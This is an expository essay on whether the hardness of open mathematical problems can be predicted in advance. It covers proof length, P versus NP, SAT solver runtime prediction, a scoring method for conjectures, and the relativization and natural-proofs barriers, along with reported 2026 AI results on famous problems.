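# Can the hardness of an open problem be detected in advance?

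## What does it mean for an open problem to be hard?

An open problem is a precise question that nobody has answered, or an engineering goal that nobody has reached. Open problems can last anywhere from a few months to centuries. The people who work on them form early views about how long each will last, and these views influence careers and budgets even though they are often wrong.

In June 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that a "huge chasm" lay between the kind of conjecture AI had just settled and the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and the company's internal Claude models proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis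 about the distribution of prime numbers.

The computing pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell erred the other way in 1958, when they predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) compares that forecast with a 1996 press report that a program had only then gained a "toehold" in pure mathematics.

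Before asking whether anyone could have told such cases apart in advance, we have to define "hard," which people use in at least five ways.

### Effort, length, discovery

In the plainest sense, the hardness of a problem is the total effort needed to solve it with the people and tools available. On this definition a problem can become easier while nobody is working on it, so a claim that a problem is hard should say when it was hard. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of preprints on open problems across mathematics. One result was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Tim Santens had thought "complete science fiction" (*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars.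 That figure covers only the additional computing for each result, not the training of the model or the human mathematics it learned from.

The length of the shortest proof is a different quantity. In the same month, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions that number theorists use to study primes, and specialists had tried for decades to exclude them. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), reports that the original proof ran to eight pages, Bryce Kerr cut it to six, and Ben Green of Oxford then cut it to five. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London asked why mathematicians had missed the proof for decades if five pages are enough.

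As Arana and Stafford (2023) explain in *On the difficulty of discovering mathematical proofs*, the philosopher Michael Detlefsen separated "verificational" complexity, the difficulty of telling whether a given text is a proof, from "discovermental" complexity, the difficulty of coming up with a proof. Logicians have many measures of the first kind and hardly any of the second. Arana and Stafford examine one candidate for the second, which turns the logical structure of a proof into a graph and measures how tangled the graph is, and they conclude that it fails. Even a good measure of that type would require a finished proof, so it could not show in advance that an open problem is hard.

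A proof can be long without being mysterious. Checkers, for example, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Researchers knew roughly how to look for a proof of this, by searching through positions, and the effort went into the computing. Timothy Chow, whom Lerma (2018) quotes in *"Mere" correctness of a proof*, finds it hard to imagine an explanatory proof of the result without brute-force calculation.

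The Jacobian conjecture shows how far apart finding and checking can lie. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length by polynomial formulas. Suppose such a map never folds or crushes space near any point; the technical condition is that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The conjecture held that another polynomial map must then undo it everywhere. Ludwig Kraus proposed a version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its modern form in 1939, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Stephen Smale, a winner of the Fields Medal, put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the coming century. In July 2026 Alpöge, using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, found this map:

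F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),  y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere. It also sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm in a few minutes that the three points land together. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a computer check of the counterexample dated the day of the announcement.

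Finding the map is harder, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For formulas of this degree, a constant determinant requires 1,329 coefficients to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. It looks less surprising in hindsight, because mathematicians have since traced it to multiplying polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic can be factored this way in three ways, which is why three inputs give the same output.

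Lastly, "hard" sometimes means that a problem has no solution. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement, and in the 1930s logicians proved that no such procedure exists. Determining whether one exists took a few decades, which makes that question only moderately hard by the standards of famous problems.

### Running time, P and NP

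Computer scientists mostly use "hard" to describe the running time of the best algorithm, and they apply it to tasks that cover infinitely many inputs, such as all possible timetables. Joe Shipman observed in *Inventional and Verificational Complexity* (1999) that Detlefsen's distinction resembles the one between P and NP, except that Detlefsen's applies to individual theorems, while P and NP concern infinite sets of questions.

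An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds the length of the input raised to some fixed power. On an input of length 100, a quadratic algorithm takes about 10,000 steps, and an algorithm that doubles its work with every extra symbol takes about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) uses a large jigsaw puzzle as one illustration. The pieces have astronomically many arrangements, but a glance shows whether a finished one fits. P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium problems, is the problem of whether every question that is quick to check in this way is also quick to answer.

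The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list, while trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ passes. 3-SAT is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

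A problem can be NP-hard without requiring exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis, which had wide support until October 2026, held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI then refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows a little more slowly than n, in proportion to n·log log n/√(log n), though the algorithm is still far slower than a polynomial-time one. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it yields no improvement for other NP-hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

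Claims like these usually concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. They are also asymptotic, meaning that they describe growth as inputs lengthen without limit, so they may mislead at realistic sizes. For example, 3SUM is the task of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. An old algorithm needs about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most specialists believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic has now lowered it to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, constant factors aside, that saves less than two per cent of the steps. Aaronson concedes in his survey that an algorithm taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps is faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ at any practical size. He defends the asymptotic view on the empirical grounds that most of the tasks in P that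 computer scientists care about have turned out to have algorithms that are fast in practice too.

A circuit is a fixed network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) through which the bits of an input pass, and its size is the number of gates. Any polynomial-time algorithm can be converted into circuits of polynomial size, one for each input length, so a proof that no circuits of polynomial size solve 3-SAT would also prove P ≠ NP. In an algebraic circuit, the gates add and multiply numbers instead. In November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no algebraic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that complexity theorists had considered this problem a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

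The claim that NP problems are hard to compute is about algorithms and infinitely many inputs, while the claim that P versus NP is hard to settle is about researchers and one question. The mathematician John Nash made both kinds of claim in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency. He conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. He then added that he could not prove this and did not expect anyone to.

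Either statement can hold without the other. No algorithm, however slow, can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but the proof fits on a page. A commenter raised this case against Fortnow's June post, which had argued that P ≠ NP is hard to prove because a proof must exclude infinitely many algorithms, including strange ones that do no searching. The commenter was right that having to exclude infinitely many algorithms does not by itself make a proof hard. Fortnow made a better argument in the same post. Researchers know no way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general except by simulating them, and a theorem shows that simulation will not settle the question.

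Confidence about a problem's answer is also separate from the problem's hardness. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis failed, and raised it to 96% after the result on permanents. The question was still open in late November 2026. Dean and Naibo argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult, but their argument rests on the infinite class of all provable statements, and any single conjecture may be an easy member of that class.

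### Signals, and how to score them

A hardness signal is anything observable before a problem is solved that people take as evidence that the problem is hard. Three kinds are common. An impossibility theorem proves that no solution of a stated kind exists, as logicians did in the 1930s for the procedure Hilbert sought. A barrier theorem proves that a whole family of methods cannot settle a question, but leaves open whether other methods can. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) counts three barrier theorems around P versus NP. Convergent failure occurs when many separate attempts fail at the same obstacle. The number of failed attempts alone is less informative, because they may have failed for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of time.

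To be of any use, a signal has to appear before the solution does, and it has to appear more often for hard problems than for easy ones. People tend to forget the comparison with easy problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 problems in every 1,000 are hard by some agreed cutoff, and that a signal shows up for 60% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones:

| | Hard (100) | Easy (900) |
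|---|---|---|
| Signal seen | 60 hits | 180 false alarms |
| No signal | 40 misses | 720 correct all-clears |

Seeing the signal should raise the estimated chance that the problem is hard from 10% to 25% (60 out of 240), and not seeing it should lower the chance to about 5%. The signal is three times as common among hard problems, but most problems that show it are still easy because easy problems are so numerous in this example. If 60% of the easy problems had shown it as well, seeing it would not have changed the estimate.

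Real cases are harder to place in the table than invented ones. Simon and Newell's theorem-proving computer is a miss, because the goal did not look hard but took nearly four times as long as they had allowed. P versus NP has all the signs of hardness and has been open since 1971, but it counts as a hit only provisionally. Gasarch's post is the most instructive case. Around 2024, in an unpublished text, he explained why he believed that several tasks have no substantially faster algorithm, including 3SUM, 3-SAT and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. One of his reasons in each case was that many people had tried and failed to find one. All three beliefs turned out false in October 2026. A similar assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out true, and he scores himself one out of four.

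Whether those three count as false alarms depends on what "hard" means. The failed attempts suggested that no faster algorithm existed, which was wrong. They also suggested that finding one would take a lot of effort with the tools of the time, which seems right, since nobody managed it until a new kind of tool arrived.

Testing whether a signal predicts the hardness of open problems runs into a selection problem. Mathematicians pose conjectures all the time, and Dean and Naibo remark that some get a quick answer and others do not. Those answered quickly become lemmas or exercises, or are forgotten, while the rest acquire names and prizes. The famous open problems are therefore almost all hard, and anyone who takes examples only from them can find a signal in every one without learning how common it is among easy problems.

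Age also produces signals of hardness. A problem that has been open for a century has had more time to collect failed attempts, and researchers have little reason to look for a barrier theorem until they have tried and failed to solve the problem. A signal can therefore correlate with how long problems stayed open in the historical record and still add no information beyond their age. A fair test measures how long a problem stays open after the signal appears, and compares it with problems of the same age that lacked the signal.

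The AI results of 2026 have the opposite bias, since solved problems make the news. OpenAI's October release contained 372 results. Leech and colleagues report that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which puts the rate of full solutions at about 6%. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. These rates also depend on which problems OpenAI chose, so none of them is the chance that the model would solve an open problem picked at random. Testing a hardness signal on this material would require comparing how often it had appeared beforehand among the 372 with how often it had appeared among the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress.

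## Could any general procedure measure hardness?

No general procedure can take any mathematical statement and reliably return a number for how hard it is to prove. Logicians have known this since the 1930s, and the proof takes only a few steps.

Fix a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, and write proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check any proposed proof line by line. Suppose that some computable function B gave a limit on proof length: every provable statement of n symbols would have a proof of at most B(n) symbols. To find out whether a given statement is provable, a computer could then

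1. count the statement's symbols, n, and calculate B(n);
2. list every string of at most B(n) symbols, which is a long but finite list;
3. check whether any string on the list is a proof of the statement.

If the computer finds a proof, the statement is provable, and if it reaches the end of the list without finding one, it isn't. This would be hopelessly slow, but it would always finish with the right answer. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always decide whether a statement is provable for logic in general. Dean and Naibo explain that the same holds for every consistent system that has a computable list of axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. So no computable B exists.

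A limit still exists for each n, because only finitely many statements have n symbols. But it outgrows every function that a computer can calculate, including 2ⁿ and any function built by applying it repeatedly, so some short theorems have no proof that would fit in the observable universe. Rough estimates are impossible too. If a program could estimate the proof length of every provable statement to within a factor of a million, multiplying its estimates by a million would give B. Producing a proof includes writing it down, so a reliable upper limit on effort would also limit the proof's length, and no program can compute one for every provable statement.

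The theorem rules out a method that works for all statements, or for all but finitely many, but a method could still be right 99% of the time, or right about the kinds of statements that mathematicians pose. The theorem also concerns only upper limits on proof length. A computer can in principle test any lower limit L by checking whether any string of up to L symbols is a proof of the statement.

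### Gödel on the length of proofs

The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that moving to a stronger system can make some proofs much shorter. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems of the weaker system have no proof there of length f(L) or less, where L is the length of their shortest proof in the stronger system.

A sentence that refers to itself shows how this can happen. Take a consistent system S and the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." If S had a proof that short, S could verify that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence, and S would contradict itself. So the sentence is true. S can prove it by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A stronger system that can prove S consistent can prove the sentence in perhaps a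 few pages, because it can repeat the argument in this paragraph.

Dean and Naibo remark that the statements behind a related 1971 result by Rohit Parikh are contrived, and so is the sentence discussed here. No famous open problem is known to be hard for this reason. Still, the theorem shows how strongly hardness can depend on the available tools, because no computable function limits how much stronger axioms can shorten a proof.

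Gödel returned to the subject in March 1956, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. This time he fixed the length of the proof in advance. A machine can decide whether a given formula has a proof of length n by checking every possible proof of that length. Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

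If a ten-page proof has 20,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100, trying every string would take about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. A machine that needed only n² steps to search for proofs of n symbols would take 400 million steps, which a laptop can handle in seconds if each step is simple. Such a machine could be used to measure one aspect of hardness, since it could show that a conjecture has no proof under ten pages, or under a thousand.

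Gödel's question is a form of what is now called P versus NP. Proofs are quick to check, so his task belongs to NP (with n counted as part of the input's length), and it is also as hard as anything in NP. A polynomial-time method for it therefore exists if and only if P = NP. Von Neumann was already seriously ill when Gödel wrote, and no reply is known.

### Is finding proofs inherently difficult?

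Dean and Naibo use these results to argue that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions in mathematics. Their argument has three premises:

- Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and its difficulty is accurately measured by where the task "decide whether this statement is provable" falls in the classifications of computability and complexity theory.
- For a wide range of relevant axiom systems, the task falls high in those classifications.
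- If a task falls high, no computer that we can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary cases of it.

Theorems establish the second premise, even for some areas where a decision procedure exists. One such area is Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Mojżesz Presburger showed around 1930 that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such procedure needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, for some constant c and all large enough n. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Rabin concluded that the poor performance of the theorem-proving programs of his day might be inherent in the task.

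The first premise is the weak one, because the classifications describe the worst case and mathematicians do not pick statements at random. Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves. For example, testing whether a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is prime has long been easier than testing an arbitrary number of the same size, because a special test exists. The open questions that arise naturally in mathematics might also be an easy special case. Dean and Naibo consider this possibility important but leave it unresolved. They also say that it would count against the relevance of their argument if automated methods settled a longstanding, high-profile question, but in 2024 they knew of no example.

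They did know of smaller successes, and they examined three:

- In 1996 William McCune's program EQP settled the Robbins problem, which asked whether three short axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra. The successful run took eight days and attempted about 2.6 million rewriting steps, and the final derivation has 13 lines.
- In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither group contains whole numbers with a² + b² = c², and that this stops being possible at 7,825. The proof takes up more than 200 terabytes.
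- FunSearch, a system built around a language model, found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three points evenly spaced along a line. The previous record was 496.

From these cases, Dean and Naibo concluded that AI methods amount to brute force, generating candidates and testing them one by one. They also concluded that the statements these methods settle have low logical complexity. Each is, in effect, a claim that an object exists with some property a computer can check. Famous conjectures tend to have more complex forms. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain check, so a search could find a counterexample but could never prove the hypothesis. P ≠ NP appears to be one level more complex, with the form "for every x there is a y".

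The results of 2026 contradict the second conclusion. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem that no polynomial-size algebraic circuits compute the permanent has the same form as P ≠ NP: for every polynomial limit on the number of gates, there is a matrix size at which circuits within that limit fail. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has the logical form that fits the pattern, since it is a single object that anyone can check. But "brute force" is a poor description of how it was found, since Tao thought such a search was unlikely to find the map.

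Dean and Naibo could defend their claim with their own observation that "this statement has a proof" is itself a claim that a checkable object exists. Any AI proof would then count as a successful search for a text. But on that reading every provable statement has low complexity, so the claim can't be used to predict anything. The term "brute force" has a similar problem. FunSearch went through about 2.5 million rounds, whereas an exhaustive search of the grid would have had to consider more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ sets. If a search that skips nearly all the candidates still counts as brute force, we can't use the label to identify which problems are out of reach.

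The two philosophers also suggest, cautiously, that logical complexity might be a first indication of how hard a proof is to discover, since the famous conjectures with complex forms had stayed open for so long. Logical complexity would be a convenient signal because we can often read it off the statement, but easy problems can have the same logical form as hard ones. "The square of every even number is divisible by four" has the same form as the Riemann hypothesis, and so do many other school exercises.

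### Predicting the running time of SAT solvers

Computers can predict hardness in advance, case by case and with measurable accuracy, for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT in which conditions can have any length. They predict how long a particular program, called a solver, will take on a particular formula.

The simplest example uses random formulas. Each formula has n true-or-false variables and m conditions, called clauses. Each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. A clause rules out one eighth of the 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false, so an average of 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ assignments satisfy all m clauses. This average drops below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable. In experiments, however, nearly all large random formulas have a solution below about 4.26 clauses per variable, and hardly any do above it. The average stays above one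 between these two ratios because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

The running time of typical solvers peaks near the same point. With far fewer clauses, there are so many solutions that a solver soon finds one, while with far more, it quickly reaches a contradiction whichever way it starts. Near 4.26, a solver often has to fix many variables before it reaches a contradiction that rules out its first choices. So for random formulas of a given size, the ratio of clauses to variables is a good indicator of hardness before any solving starts.

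Formulas from practical applications have more structure, and the ratio alone is a poor guide to their hardness. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, therefore described each formula by 138 features. Some are simple counts, such as the numbers of variables and clauses. Others describe the network formed by variables that share a clause, or the balance between plain and negated variables. "Probing" features come from running a solver for a couple of seconds and recording how far it gets. The team ran real solvers on large collections of formulas, for up to an hour per run, and trained several statistical models to predict the logarithm of the running time. They then tested the models on formulas not used in training.

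The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The running times of the solver Minisat varied by almost six orders of magnitude on a mixture of industrial, handmade and random formulas from solver competitions, and the forest's predictions were typically off by a factor of about three. On one set of hardware-verification formulas, using all the features instead of only the basic size counts reduced the typical error from a factor of about 13 to about 1.5.

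The program *SATzilla* put these predictions to use by estimating how long each of several solvers would take on a formula and then running the most promising one. It won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. The paper describing it, also titled *SATzilla*, acknowledges that nobody can determine exactly how long an arbitrary solver will take on an arbitrary formula without running it. The program relies on a learned approximation, so its success does not conflict with the negative theorems.

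Later work shows that such a predictor needs updating. *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024* (Shavit and Hoos, 2024) found that the 2012 software could not compute even the preliminary features for more than a fifth of the formulas in the 2023 competition, mainly because formulas had grown. Updated software reduced the error for all of the ten best solvers in each of the 2022 and 2023 competitions, in one case from a factor of about seven to a factor of about five. Both errors are larger than the factor of three for Minisat, but the formulas and solvers differ too much for a direct comparison. *GraphBench* (2025) has since made runtime prediction a standard test for neural networks that take the formula's network as input. It lists randomness in solvers' running times as one source of error, which no choice of features can remove.

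Which formulas are hard also depends on the solver. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) studies neural-network solvers that pass messages between variables and clauses. These solvers struggle when too much information must pass through a few connections, which the average number of clauses per variable can fail to reflect. The paper proposes multiplying that average by a measure of how strongly the formula's graph is curved, which reflects these bottlenecks.

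### What a one-off problem lacks

Runtime prediction works because the forecaster can time a fixed solver on many solved formulas of the same kind. For an open problem like P versus NP, there is no large collection of similar questions with known solution times, and the "solver" is a changing community of people and machines. Even if a forecaster had learned by 2024 how mathematicians' effort depends on the features of a conjecture, that knowledge would have been out of date by 2026 because the community and its machines had changed.

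Hutter and colleagues met this difficulty on a small scale. Besides SAT, they predicted running times for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of places. They used two large sets of randomly generated maps and TSPLIB, a varied collection of well-known cases. One regression method that had worked well on the random maps made a few absurd predictions on TSPLIB, which raised its error for one solver to about 120 orders of magnitude. Random forests did better, but the team judged the collection too small to show reliably which features helped. A list of famous open problems is also small and varied, and its members have even less in common.

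Unfinished cases are also a problem. When a solver hit the one-hour limit, the main experiments recorded its time as one hour, so a formula that needed two hours looked the same as one that needed two centuries. Hutter and colleagues improved their predictions by using methods from medical statistics that account for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Any data set of open problems has the same gap, because we know only that the unsolved ones have lasted until now.

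Probing carries over most naturally to open problems. A first serious attempt on a problem, like a two-second run of a SAT solver, shows how far the standard methods get and where they stop. But a SAT forecaster can look up what happened to hundreds of other formulas that behaved similarly after two seconds, and hardly any such records exist for open problems.

### A score for conjectures

Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, nevertheless tried in June 2026 to put a number on individual conjectures. The occasion was a practical one. HypothesiX, a conjecture-generating program built on OpenAI's GPT-5, had produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers, and somebody had to decide which of them were worth attention. Das chose 18 well-known unsolved problems about primes as a reference set and gave each a mark from 1 to 10 on six features, based on the literature. The marks for three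 of them were:

| Feature | Riemann | Chowla | Firoozbakht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent forms and strong consequences | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Strength of the axioms and methods a proof would need | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Known results related to it | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| How well computers can check individual cases | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Results that assume it is true | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Reductions to known hard problems | 10 | 6 | 2 |
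| **Final score (0 to 1)** | **1.00** | **0.00** | **0.76** |

Chowla's conjecture is roughly that, in the long run, knowing whether a number has an even or odd count of prime factors doesn't help predict the same for its neighbours. Firoozbakht's conjecture is that the nth root of the nth prime keeps decreasing as n grows.

To get the final score, Das first calculates the Mahalanobis distance between a conjecture's marks on six features and the average marks of the reference set. This distance adjusts for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Its formula is d² = (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ), where θ is the list of six marks, μ is the average list and Σ is the covariance matrix. The score is the share of the other reference conjectures that are no farther from the average. The Riemann hypothesis gets 1 by construction.

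This measures how unusual a conjecture is within the set, not how hard it is. Distance from the average counts equally in both directions, so low marks can raise the score as easily as high ones. Firoozbakht's conjecture has lower marks than Chowla's on five of the six features, yet it scores 0.76 and Chowla's scores zero. Das acknowledges the zero, describes Chowla's conjecture as widely regarded as harder and deeper than the Riemann hypothesis, and explains that a low score means a central position among known problems, not triviality. That explanation is fair, but it makes the score unsuitable for ranking problems by hardness.

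Three of the features count consequences, related results and papers that build on the conjecture, all of which accumulate as a problem becomes old and famous. A very hard question posed last week would score low on all three. The second feature, the strength of the methods a proof would need, is closest to hardness, but nobody can know it before there is a proof.

The method marks a new conjecture by comparing its wording with that of the 18 reference problems and taking a weighted average of the marks of the most similar ones, which it refines in a second pass. Das proves one of the program's 78 conjectures in about a page, yet that conjecture's estimated mark for the strength of the required methods is 7.06, higher than the 5 for Legendre's conjecture, an unsolved problem in the reference set. The new conjecture is about objects similar to those in the hard problems, so the method gives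 it similar marks.

Das lists some limitations, including the dependence on marks taken from the literature and the small reference set, so scores can change only in steps of about 0.06. Because every estimate is an average of existing marks, a conjecture more extreme than all 18 would also score too low. More fundamentally, Das never compared the scores with how long any conjecture took to prove. Das couldn't do this with the reference set because all 18 problems were unsolved when chosen. At least one now has a solution date, since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Das had fixed as the top of the scale, five months later.

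## How can one prove that known methods will fail?

A barrier theorem shows that a certain kind of method cannot settle an open question, whereas Das's score was meant to estimate a conjecture's hardness from its description. Mathematicians can prove a barrier theorem without knowing the answer to the question, by showing that the method would also prove something false and so cannot be sound.

Aaronson gives the example of an argument that 3-SAT must take exponential time because n variables have 2ⁿ assignments and any algorithm has to spend at least one step rejecting each. The same argument applies to 2-SAT, in which every condition contains two variables instead of three. But 2-SAT has a linear-time algorithm, so we know the argument is wrong without having found the faulty step. The three barriers around P versus NP apply this kind of check to large classes of arguments at once.

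### Relativization

Stephen Cook posed the P versus NP problem in 1971 and suspected that P ≠ NP. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) quotes his remark that a proof was worth "considerable effort". Researchers started with diagonalization, which Turing had used to show that some tasks have no algorithm.

In the 1960s Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns adapted diagonalization to running times. One example is the task of deciding whether a given program stops within 2ⁿ steps, where the input includes n zeros as padding. A computer can do this in exponential time by running the program and counting its steps. If some algorithm could do it in polynomial time, somebody could write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text. If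 it does, Contrary runs forever, and if it doesn't, Contrary stops. But then if Contrary stops within 2ⁿ steps when run on its own text, it runs forever. If it doesn't, it stops after polynomially many steps, which is fewer than 2ⁿ once n is large. Both cases are contradictions, so the task has no polynomial-time algorithm.

This proof only runs the supposed algorithm and reverses its answer, without examining how the algorithm works, so it would work unchanged if every program in it had the same extra ability. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, showed that proofs with this property cannot settle whether P equals NP.

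The extra ability is an oracle, an imaginary device that tells a program in a single step whether any given string of zeros and ones belongs to a fixed set A. With this oracle, P becomes Pᴬ, the class of questions that polynomial-time programs can answer with the oracle's help. NP becomes NPᴬ, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that such programs can check with the oracle's help. An argument relativizes if it remains valid whenever all the machines in it gain the same oracle.

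The barrier consists of two oracles that give opposite results. The first, A, answers the hardest questions in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time program with access to A can answer anything in PSPACE, because it can translate any such question into a question for A. Access to short proofs adds nothing, because a computer with polynomial memory could try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory, and work out A's answers itself. So Pᴬ = NPᴬ = PSPACE.

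For the other oracle, B, consider the question "Does B contain a string of length n?" A "yes" has a short proof, namely the string, and checking it takes one query. The question therefore belongs to NPᴮ. Baker and colleagues fill B in such a way that every polynomial-time program gets this question wrong at least once:

1. They take the next program on a list of all polynomial-time programs and pick a length n so large that the program has no time to ask about all 2ⁿ strings. At n = 100, a program that takes n² steps can ask about at most 10,000 of some 10³⁰.
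2. They run the program and answer "no" whenever it asks about a string of that length.
3. If the program concludes that B contains such a string, they put none in. If it concludes that B contains none, they put in one that it never asked about.
4. They move on to much greater lengths, so that later additions cannot affect the earlier runs.

No program on the list answers the question correctly for every n, so Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

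A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also prove Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ, and one that P = NP would also prove Pᴮ = NPᴮ. Since Pᴬ ≠ NPᴬ and Pᴮ = NPᴮ are both false, no relativizing argument can settle the question. This result relies on no unproved conjecture, but it depends on how machines consult the oracle. The 1975 paper mentions a variant in which the machine must read through a tape listing the oracle's strings in order. In that variant, if P = NP, the two classes are equal for every oracle.

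The relativization barrier does not apply to any argument that uses a fact about computation that fails when machines have access to an oracle. Baker and colleagues recommended studying specific, natural problems instead of general constructions.

### Natural proofs

Circuits seemed to offer the right kind of facts, because a proof about circuits can use what individual gates do. Claude Shannon had shown in 1949 that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs at least about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But his counting argument does not identify any such function. To prove P ≠ NP this way, researchers had to show that a specific function in NP, such as 3-SAT, needs more than polynomially many gates.

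In the 1980s, researchers proved lower bounds on the size of restricted circuits. One kind has a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each of which may take any number of inputs. Such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 0 makes an AND gate's output constant, and a single 1 does the same for an OR gate, so the layers drop out one after another. If the circuit has too few gates, it ends up depending on only a few of the bits that remain free, but parity depends on all of them.

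The plan was to extend such methods to stronger and stronger circuits until they covered all circuits of polynomial size. In *Natural Proofs* (1999, first presented in 1994), Razborov and Rudich gave strong evidence that the plan could not succeed. They examined the known proofs about circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates and found that all had the same structure. Each proof identified a property of functions, showed that no small circuit of the relevant kind computes a function with that property, and showed that the function of interest has it.

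To define the properties they had in mind, write out a function of n bits as its truth table, the list of its outputs for all N = 2ⁿ inputs. For n = 20 the list has about a million entries. A property is natural, and useful for proving P ≠ NP, if it meets three conditions:

- Constructivity: a computer that has the whole truth table can check for the property in time polynomial in N.
- Largeness: a randomly chosen function has the property with probability at least 1/Nᵏ, for some fixed k.
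- Usefulness: functions with the property have no circuits of polynomial size.

Strictly, only some narrower version of the property has to meet the first two conditions. The proof about parity uses the property that the function never becomes constant when all but a certain number of its input bits are fixed. Nearly all random functions have this property. A computer can check for it by going through every way of fixing some bits and leaving the rest free. For 20 bits, there are about 3.5 billion ways, which is less than N². The property is constructive and large, and it is useful against circuits with a fixed number of layers, though not against all polynomial-size circuits.

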